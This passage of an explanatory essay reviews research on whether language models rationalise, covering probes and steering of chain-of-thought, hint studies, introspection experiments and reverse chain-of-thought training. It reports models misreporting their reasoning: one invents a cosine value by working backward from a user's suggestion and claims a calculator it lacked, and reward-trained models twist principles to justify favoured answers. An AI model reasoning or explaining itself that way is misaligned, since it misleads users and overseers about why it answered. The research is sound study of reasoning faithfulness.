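Cox and colleagues also looked inside their five models at the last moment before the reasoning began, when the network had just processed the colon in "Let's think step by step:". They averaged the internal activity over questions that the model went on to answer with yes, did the same for no, and subtracted one average from the other:

**w** = (average activity before "yes") − (average activity before "no")

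The more closely the activity on a new question points in the direction of **w**, the more strongly the probe predicts a yes. The researchers scored the predictions by AUC, the chance that the probe ranks a randomly chosen yes above a randomly chosen no, which is 0.5 for guessing. For Gemma 2 9B, the results were:

| Task | Accuracy without steps | Accuracy with steps | AUC before the first step |
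|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 87.4% | 87.8% | 0.999 |
| Social acceptability | 89.8% | 88.6% | 0.996 |
| Sport | 77.8% | 89.0% | 0.956 |
| Logical deduction | 65.4% | 89.6% | 0.878 |

The probe did best where the reasoning steps added nothing to accuracy and worst where they added most. One would expect this if the model reached some answers immediately and worked out others as it wrote the steps.

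An answer can be predictable before it has been decided. A teacher can predict what a good pupil will say to 17 × 6 before the pupil has worked it out. The researchers therefore intervened while the model wrote, adding a multiple of **w** to its internal activity to push it towards yes, or subtracting a multiple to push it towards no. This changed more answers than pushing equally hard in a random direction.

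The reasoning often changed to suit the new answer. Asked whether a sentence about the footballer Lionel Messi was plausible, one model normally stated a true fact and answered correctly. When pushed towards yes, it wrote that Messi is a basketball player and called the sentence plausible. Cox and colleagues call this confabulation. In other cases the steps stayed true but the conclusion contradicted them. One model wrote that a sports car was older than a jeep and the jeep older than a wagon, then agreed that the sports car was the newest.

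In a random sample of 200 changed answers, 47 were confabulations and 40 had true premises that didn't support the conclusion. In another 108, the premises were false and the conclusion didn't follow from them, which looks more like general damage to the model's reasoning. The researchers also kept steering the model while it wrote its final answer, so they may sometimes have changed that answer directly rather than an earlier decision.

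The results are still good evidence of post-hoc reasoning in small models on easy questions. They don't show motivated reasoning in ordinary use, because the researchers supplied the push. They also don't carry over neatly to reasoning models. In GPT-OSS 20B, the probes were considerably weaker on every task except anachronisms, and pushing along **w** had almost no more effect than pushing in a random direction. Cox and colleagues suggest that such models decide more within the chain of thought, because their training rewards reasoning that leads to correct answers.

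Even the near-perfect probes may not detect the verdict itself. When the researchers translated the directions into words, those for anachronisms often came out as "impossible". The network may have represented something in the sentence as impossible. That is a good reason for the answer, and the same reason appears in the reasoning steps that follow.

### Working backwards from a suggestion

The clearest case of motivated reasoning comes from a study that traced the computation inside Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model had to find cos(23423), which it can't calculate directly, and multiply it by 5. The user said he had worked the problem out by hand and got 4. The model wrote that the cosine was 0.8, as if it had calculated it, but internally it had worked backward by dividing the user's 4 by 5.

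The researchers confirmed this by suppressing the activity that represented the 4, the 5 and the division, which made the model less likely to write 0.8. When they changed the user's suggestion, the model's steps changed to lead to the new number. On a problem that needed only the square root of 0.64, the model calculated it correctly whatever the user suggested. On the cosine problem with no suggestion, it claimed to have used a calculator, which it didn't have, and seems to have guessed.

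The user's answer was some evidence about the final result, so the model might reasonably have trusted it. But it wasn't evidence that anybody had calculated the cosine, and a user who wanted his work checked would have taken the invented 0.8 as independent support. The model's reasoning was both motivated and post-hoc, since it had the target before it produced the step leading there. However, the example is artificial, and the researchers chose it with a clear idea of what they would find.

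In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) looked for the same thing on a larger scale. They gave three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters multiple-choice questions with and without hints. Suppose a model answers A without a hint. If it switches to B when a hint favours B, they call its reasoning motivated. If it stays with A despite that hint, they call its reasoning resistant. If the hint favours A and the model answers A, they call its reasoning aligned, since the model would have given that answer anyway. They kept only cases in which the chain of thought didn't mention the hint.

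Probes applied before a model had written any reasoning could predict whether its answer would count as motivated, with AUCs between 0.65 and 0.82. They distinguished motivated answers from aligned ones about as well as GPT-5 nano, a small language model that read the whole chain of thought. Probes applied after the reasoning did better than GPT-5 nano.

These scores are well above chance but far below those of Cox and colleagues, and they may not reflect an early decision. The probe might instead detect that the model is unsure of the answer and therefore easily led, just as a teacher may be able to tell which pupils will copy from a neighbour because she knows who hasn't revised. Mirtaheri and Belkin leave open which features of the activity their probes rely on.

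They also used probes to trace the hint through the reasoning. In one set of tests on Qwen-3-8B, a probe identified the option the hint favoured with 99 per cent accuracy at the start. Accuracy fell almost to chance (25 per cent) in the middle and rose to 95 per cent at the end. The hint was still in the prompt, so the model may have drawn on it again just before answering. But probes could also recover the hint at the end when the model had rejected it, so recovering it doesn't show that the model used it. By their definition the answers are motivated, because the hint changed them, but in most individual cases the experiment shows only that the reasoning omitted a cause of the answer. Unlike the study of the cosine, it doesn't show that the hint shaped any particular step.

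### When the steps do the work

On hard problems, models often can't reach the answer without writing out the steps. Liu and colleagues tested the model Qwen3-4B on three tasks: counting the swaps needed to make a string of 0s and 1s alternate, calculating dates, and finding the largest island of connected 1s in a grid. It solved 15 to 18 per cent of the problems without a chain of thought and 92.5 to 100 per cent with one. They picked these tasks because the difference was so large, so the results show that the steps can be indispensable but don't measure how often they are.

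The model may need only the extra computation that comes with writing more tokens, not the content of the steps. To test this, Liu and colleagues replaced the chain of thought with an equally long one about an unrelated task. If the answer remains just as probable, the content of the original chain contributed nothing. They also trained a version of their model to write about an unrelated task while solving a problem, for instance about calendars while it solved a problem about strings. The test distinguished this version from the normal one.

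In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) compared how two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, handle easy and hard questions. The easier questions came from MMLU, which mostly tests recall, and the harder ones from GPQA-Diamond, which has graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics. At each point in the reasoning, the researchers tried to predict the final answer with a probe and by making the model answer immediately. They also had another language model read the reasoning so far and identify which answer, if any, the text had reached.

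On MMLU, the probe and the forced answers were highly accurate from the beginning, long before a reader of the text could tell the answer. On GPQA-Diamond, the probe, the forced answers and the reader all began near chance and improved together. The average difference between the probe's and the reader's rates of improvement was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond for DeepSeek-R1. For GPT-OSS it was 0.435 and 0.227, so on hard questions too, some of that model's written reasoning revealed the answer later than its internal state did.

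Stopping the models once the probe was confident cut token use by up to 80 per cent on MMLU and 30 per cent on GPQA-Diamond, with similar accuracy. Much of the reasoning on easy questions was therefore post-hoc. Nothing suggests that it was motivated, because the models seem to have recalled the answer and kept writing. Sudden realisations and returns to earlier steps almost always occurred on questions where the probe also showed a large shift, so these passages weren't purely performative.

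*When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) gives a reason to be careful with such probes. It applied a similar method to a much smaller reasoning model, with 7 billion parameters, and couldn't read the final answer early. Just before the model first mentioned an option it would later reject, the probe identified that option 79 per cent of the time and the final answer only 30 per cent of the time. Guessing would be right about 25 per cent of the time. A probe may therefore detect the letter the model is about to write rather than the answer it has settled on. The paper doesn't treat this result as contradicting Boppana and colleagues, who had found that answers are harder to read early in smaller models. The forced answers in Boppana and colleagues' study also support their conclusion without relying on a probe.

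Task difficulty seems to explain much of the disagreement between studies. The subtitle of *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) states that difficulty "shapes the causal role" of the chain of thought, and *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites earlier findings that reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to do the task. In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"*, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, suggests treating a chain of thought as a scratchpad for tasks that require memory or planning, and not as an account of everything that affected the answer. A scratchpad can reveal a lot about how a model solved a problem even if it omits a hint.

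However, reasoning steps can be necessary and still incomplete. A model may need two pages of calculations to compare two investments, yet choose optimistic figures for the one the user already owns. Removing the calculations would change its answer, so they would pass a test of necessity, even though the user's ownership appears nowhere in them.

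## Does the human idea of rationalising fit a language model?

A model that picks optimistic figures for the investment its user already owns looks much like Dana, who kept the newspaper seller's $20. Dana decided to keep the money before she looked for reasons. She wanted it, and her excuse about the wet newspapers was not why she kept it, though she half believed it was. She later relied on the same excuse when she judged Julio. These five features usually occur together in people, so we rarely need to separate them, but in a model each can occur without the others.

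### Fixing the answer first

A model's answer is fixed in advance if it stays the same whatever steps the model then writes. Small models' answers often seem to be fixed in this way on easy questions, but that doesn't make the models rationalisers. A model can reach an answer at once for the same reason it later writes down, as a reader does on spotting Ralph's iPhone at Iwo Jima.

It is harder to say whether a model is rationalising when it explains why 91 is not prime. Suppose it learned from its training text that 91 is not prime, and then writes that 7 × 13 = 91. The multiplication did not produce the answer, so on a strict reading of the definition used so far, the model is rationalising. But a teacher who knows the answer by heart does the same for a pupil. She is proving the answer, not describing how she learned it, and her proof would convince even someone who had hoped that 91 was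 prime. The model would misdescribe how it reached the answer only if it claimed to have done so by testing whether 7 divides 91.

Cox and colleagues add that post-hoc reasoning can be efficient. A model with limited computation gains little from working out an answer it already has. For the same reason, a confident model may discount steps that contradict its first answer. Returning to that answer is right if the mistake is in the steps, but if the answer was wrong, the model has to invent a premise or ignore a true one to keep it.

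### Can reward be a motive?

In Schwitzgebel and Ellis's account, Dana's wish for the money mattered because it made a conclusion attractive without being evidence for it. Something in a model could have the same effect without the model feeling anything, and its most likely source is reward in training.

Howe and Carroll (2025), in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, rewarded a small Llama model for one kind of answer and then gave it written principles that called for the opposite. In one of five versions of the experiment, they rewarded it for recommending an immediate payoff over a larger one later, though under the principles it should have recommended the later one. Over ten rounds of training, the models followed the principles less and less, and increasingly misread them or played them down. One model reasoned that a racist essay would be good for society because it would anger people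 and lead them to fight racism. A model rewarded for caution and a model rewarded for taking risks each produced arguments for what its training had favoured.

Another language model rated how motivated the reasoning was on a scale from 1 to 5. When one of the researchers scored 50 examples by hand, the two scores matched exactly in 27 and were within a point in 46. A bigger worry is that the main prompt had the model give the answer it thought correct before it worked through the principles, which could encourage it to defend that answer. When the prompt was simply to follow the principles, motivated reasoning still usually increased, though less smoothly.

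The nearest thing to a motive in the model is the tendency that the reward left in its weights. The reward itself is not the motive, because engineers calculate it during training and there is none to win when a user talks to the finished model. Similarly, evolution favoured ancestors who liked sugar, but someone who reaches for a cake wants the cake, not descendants. Even if a sceptic is right that this tendency is only a habit of giving certain answers, and that text leading up to an answer tends to agree with it, the habit still favours a conclusion without being evidence for it. Schwitzgebel and Ellis's account requires nothing more. The experiment doesn't test whether the model also *wants* the conclusion.

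Howe and Carroll also point out that a chain of thought could be a perfectly faithful record of motivated reasoning. Similarly, a man could honestly record in his diary every bad argument that persuaded him to buy a sports car.

Schwitzgebel and Ellis said that rationalising requires opportunity as well as motive, and models show something similar. Mirtaheri and Belkin found that their models resisted hints most often on algebra problems and followed them much more often on common-sense questions, where it is harder to show that an answer is wrong.

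### Stated and real grounds

The mismatch between stated and real grounds is the part of the human idea that best fits a language model, because researchers can test for it directly. Rastogi (2026) tested for it in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, using questions that offered several candidates, each with a short profile. One model rejected a film called *The Hole in the Wall* because its profile "does not mention the director's death". When Rastogi added a sentence giving the director's date of death, the model chose the film and cited the new sentence. When he instead added an irrelevant sentence of similar length, the model kept its original choice and gave the same reason for rejecting the film.

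The stated reason had some influence on the choice in that case, but the general evidence is weaker. In one of Rastogi's runs, with three small models, when only one of the two sentences changed the choice, it was the missing fact about 3.6 times as often as the irrelevant sentence. A run with three other models did not reproduce this result, though it may have been too small to do so. The strongest effect was unrelated to reasons. With six candidates to choose from, an irrelevant sentence changed the choice more often when Rastogi added it to the rejected profile than when he added it to a profile the model had not mentioned.

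About 32 per cent of the specific complaints were false, because the profile did contain the fact that the model called missing. Models named a missing fact in 21 per cent of cases unprompted and in 73 per cent when asked for reasons, but their answers were no more accurate when they were asked.

Sometimes a model has no real reason that its stated reason could match. In *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026), a user tells a model to choose a secret number from 1 to 10. As in the object-guessing game, the model may not settle on anything until the user asks for the number and random sampling produces a 7. In that case, if the model later explains that it chose 7 because 7 is lucky, it may have identified why 7 was a probable reply, but it isn't reporting the reason for a secret choice, because it never made one.

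### Can a model know its own grounds?

A model can be insincere about its reasons only if it represents the real reason and states another. Sincerity therefore depends on whether models have any access to their own reasons. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) distinguishes reporting lasting traits, such as a preference for risk, from reporting a current internal state.

The best quantitative evidence on traits comes from *Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini to make choices for 100 characters, such as Macbeth shopping for a flat. Each character's choices depended on five features, such as ceiling height, with random weights that the training text never stated. In new conversations, the models then reported how heavily they were weighing each feature.

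| Correlation between reported and actual weights | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Same model without the training on choices | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| After training on choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| After further training on accurate reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |

Nisbett and Wilson's participants did no better than outsiders who guessed, but the trained models did much better than the models in the top row, which could only guess. The highest correlation that researchers have found in people is about 0.80. But Plunkett and colleagues don't claim that the models introspected. Training a model to choose in a certain way may also have trained it to say that it chooses that way.

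*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) tested models' reports of their current states. Lindsey told Claude models that he might inject a thought, then added to the network the pattern of activity for a concept such as "constellations". At the best setting, Claude Opus 4.1 detected the injection and named the concept in about 20 per cent of trials. Lindsey counted a success only if the model reported the injection before it wrote the word, so that it could not have inferred the concept from its own text. In 100 trials without an injection, it never reported one.

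*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) argues that a model that detects an injected change to its internal activity may notice only that something is odd. The researchers added trials in which the prompt told the model it was obsessed with a concept, but its internal activity was left unchanged. Llama 3.1 70B could detect injections, but it did little better than chance when it had to say whether the oddity came from the prompt or from an injection. The paper also describes a simple rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever activity passes a threshold. This rule could detect injections reliably without representing anything about its own state.

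That rule could not name the concept, whereas Opus 4.1 sometimes did, and Singh and colleagues had no access to the Claude model that Lindsey tested. They wanted evidence from inside the network, and *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) provides some. It traces a causal link from changes in internal activity to the reports, and finds that the network processes information about its state before it answers. Other results are negative. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey that calls the evidence mixed, cites work by Song and colleagues in which models judged whether sentences were grammatical. Each model's judgements matched its own internal probabilities no better than they matched those of other models.

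Even the positive results fall short of what sincerity about reasons requires. A model that can report an injected word may still be unable to report why it chose option B. If it has no access to its reasons, its explanation is a guess a stranger might make, and the distinction between honesty and dishonesty does not apply to it.

### Is "confabulation" the better word?

To confabulate is to make up an explanation without meaning to deceive anyone. In another of Lindsey's experiments, the model read a sentence and had to say what word came to mind, but Lindsey wrote "bread" as its reply. When he asked whether it had meant to say that, it normally called the word an accident. If he had also injected the pattern for "bread" while it read the sentence, it was more likely to accept the word as its own and confabulate a story about why it had chosen it. In one example, it described its own story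 as bizarre and backed away from it. Injecting the pattern after the reply had no such effect, so the model seems to have consulted its earlier state.

This is close to choice blindness, in which people explained why they had picked a photograph they had rejected. Lindsey had planted some evidence that the model meant to say "bread", and the model had nothing obvious to defend, so "confabulation" fits this case better than "rationalisation". Shkolnikov uses "confabulation" for any reason that a model writes after a choice but that did not cause it. This definition doesn't require a motive or a view about whether the model is sincere.

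The word "confabulation" has drawbacks too. Some writers object that it implies that the model is asserting something, and Cox and colleagues use it more narrowly, for false premises that support an answer. It also leaves out the bias in cases like Howe and Carroll's, where the models skewed their reading of the principles towards the answers that training had favoured. A reader can ignore a reason she knows is merely made up, but if a standing bias produced it, she should also expect the next reason to lean the same way.

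### When an invented reason becomes a real one

A rationalisation can shape a person's later conduct, and it can also shape a model's later steps within a single reply. In the earlier example, a model worked backwards from a user's answer and wrote that a cosine was 0.8. If the user next asks for the size of the sine, the model can calculate √(1 − 0.8²) = 0.6. Although the model invented the 0.8 to fit an answer it already had, the 0.6 really is based on it. A statement can therefore rationalise one answer and still be a genuine reason for a later one.

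Models also stick to their own past answers. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (2025) found that a model becomes more confident in its answer, and less likely to change it on advice, when that answer is visible in its context. Mirtaheri and Belkin wrote an answer into the model's side of the conversation and then asked the model to explain its reasoning. This misled their models more often than an expert's opinion or a label hidden in the prompt did.

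A person can keep an invented reason for the rest of their life, but a model normally loses it when the conversation ends. The model keeps the reason only if a record of the conversation comes back into its context or if engineers train it on what it wrote.

### Training on justifications

Some engineers deliberately have models write justifications for answers they have been given, and call this rationalisation without meaning it as a criticism. In *STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022), a model first tries to solve many problems step by step. When it gets one wrong, the researchers show it the right answer and have it write steps that lead there. They fine-tune the model on these justifications and the solutions it got right unaided, then repeat the process. On a test of common sense, the method did about as well as fine-tuning a model 30 times larger to give answers directly.

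The model is given the conclusion in advance, so its steps did not produce it. But there need not be any bias towards a false answer, and the purpose is for the model to adopt the steps and use them to solve the next problem. Cushman's useful fictions work in much the same way. But the method depends on the steps being good. *STaR* warns that questions with only two possible answers yield many poor justifications, because a model can often reach the right answer by luck.

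Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*, studied what else this kind of training teaches. In reverse generation, a model sees a question and its answer and writes the reasoning between them, and engineers then train a second model on the result. The second model will have to reason without seeing the answer. One of their measures calculates how much the visible answer guides each token. If H is the model's uncertainty about the next token, Q the question, A the answer and R the reasoning so far, it is the average over all tokens of:

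H(next token, given Q and R) − H(next token, given Q, A and R)

If a model gives two words a 50% probability each without the answer (one bit of uncertainty) and gives one word a 100% probability with the answer (zero bits), that token contributes 1.

Telling the model not to reveal the answer until the end slightly reduced how many of the answer's words appeared in the reasoning, but raised the measure of guidance from 47.5 to 52.5 on the researchers' scale. They compare this to telling someone not to think of a white bear, since a model has to keep track of the answer to avoid it. Their own method, in which the model outlines abstract steps such as "calculate the ratio" before filling them in, lowered the measure to 33.3.

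They then trained Qwen3-8B on the different kinds of reasoning and tested it on graduate-level science questions and competition mathematics.

| Training | Science | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.1% | 70.0% |
| Reasoning written with the answer in view | 49.5% | 33.3% |
| The same, with an instruction to hide the answer | 51.0% | 35.0% |
| Outline first, from a model trained to write outlines | 56.6% | 44.2% |

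Part of the fall came from the training questions, which contained little competition mathematics. But every version used the same questions, so the 11-point difference in mathematics between the second and fourth rows must come from how the reasoning was written. On open-ended questions, where a confident and direct style may do less harm, Peng and colleagues found that reverse generation could be worth doing. In a smaller test, models scored 45.2 after training on ordinary forward reasoning, 44.0 after plain reverse generation and 55.1 with the trained outline method.

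### Is simulated reasoning still reasoning?

All of this assumes that models sometimes reason. If they only imitate reasoning, it is odd to call only some of their explanations rationalisations, because the others would be no better. In *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!*, Kempt and Lavie (2026) accept that models learned to reason by imitating people who think out loud, and that they lack human understanding. But a reasoning model tests the reasoning paths it writes down, corrects itself and gains information from its own text. Kempt and Lavie conclude that "stochastic parrots", the name Emily Bender and colleagues gave language models in 2021, suited earlier systems but no longer fits.

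Felin and Holweg, whose view Kempt and Lavie discuss, hold that reasoning is more than turning inputs into outputs. They say people start from a theory of how the world works and deduce what must or can't happen, whereas a model has only patterns in data and so can never strictly deduce anything. Iris van Rooij and colleagues argue that recreating human-level thought by computation is impossible in practice because it would take too many resources.

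The first argument is less convincing now that Lean has checked proofs written by AI. The second argument is about human thought as a whole, so it doesn't settle whether a given page of working is reasoning. Whether an imitation counts as the real thing depends on what is being imitated. An actor who pretends to be rich doesn't gain any money, but someone who imitates a swimmer's movements well enough in deep water is swimming. On hard problems, a model's written steps are like the swimmer's movements, because the model fails without them. On easy problems, it may write the same kind of steps without needing them.

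### A definition by dependence

What separates the two cases is whether the answer depends on the steps, and rationalising can be defined in the same terms:

*A model rationalises an answer if it offers reasons for it, the answer depends on something that the reasons leave out and that favours the answer without being evidence for it, and the answer would stay the same if the facts cited in the reasons were different.*

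Howe and Carroll's models rationalise by this definition, as far as the evidence goes. The model that remembers that 91 is not prime does not, because what reliable books say is evidence. The model that reveals a 7 doesn't rationalise either, because a random draw is equally likely to produce any number, so its story about luck is only confabulation. Because the definition doesn't mention wanting or sincerity, it counts the shoppers who preferred the right-most stockings as rationalisers, though they had little to defend. That is a fault in an account of people, but it is tolerable in an account of machines until somebody can tell whether a model has anything to defend.

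The definition does worse when a bias and good reasons point the same way. Suppose a model could work out that the answer to a problem is C, and the user mentions that he hopes it is C. The model may do the calculation, or it may copy the user's letter and write a calculation to fit. Deleting his remark leaves the answer at C either way, so the definition counts neither case as rationalisation. The probes that Mirtaheri and Belkin trained can't separate the two cases, because they labelled their examples by this same test and marked every such answer "aligned". Someone would have to trace the computation inside the network, as researchers did for the cosine, to see whether the user's C influenced the steps.
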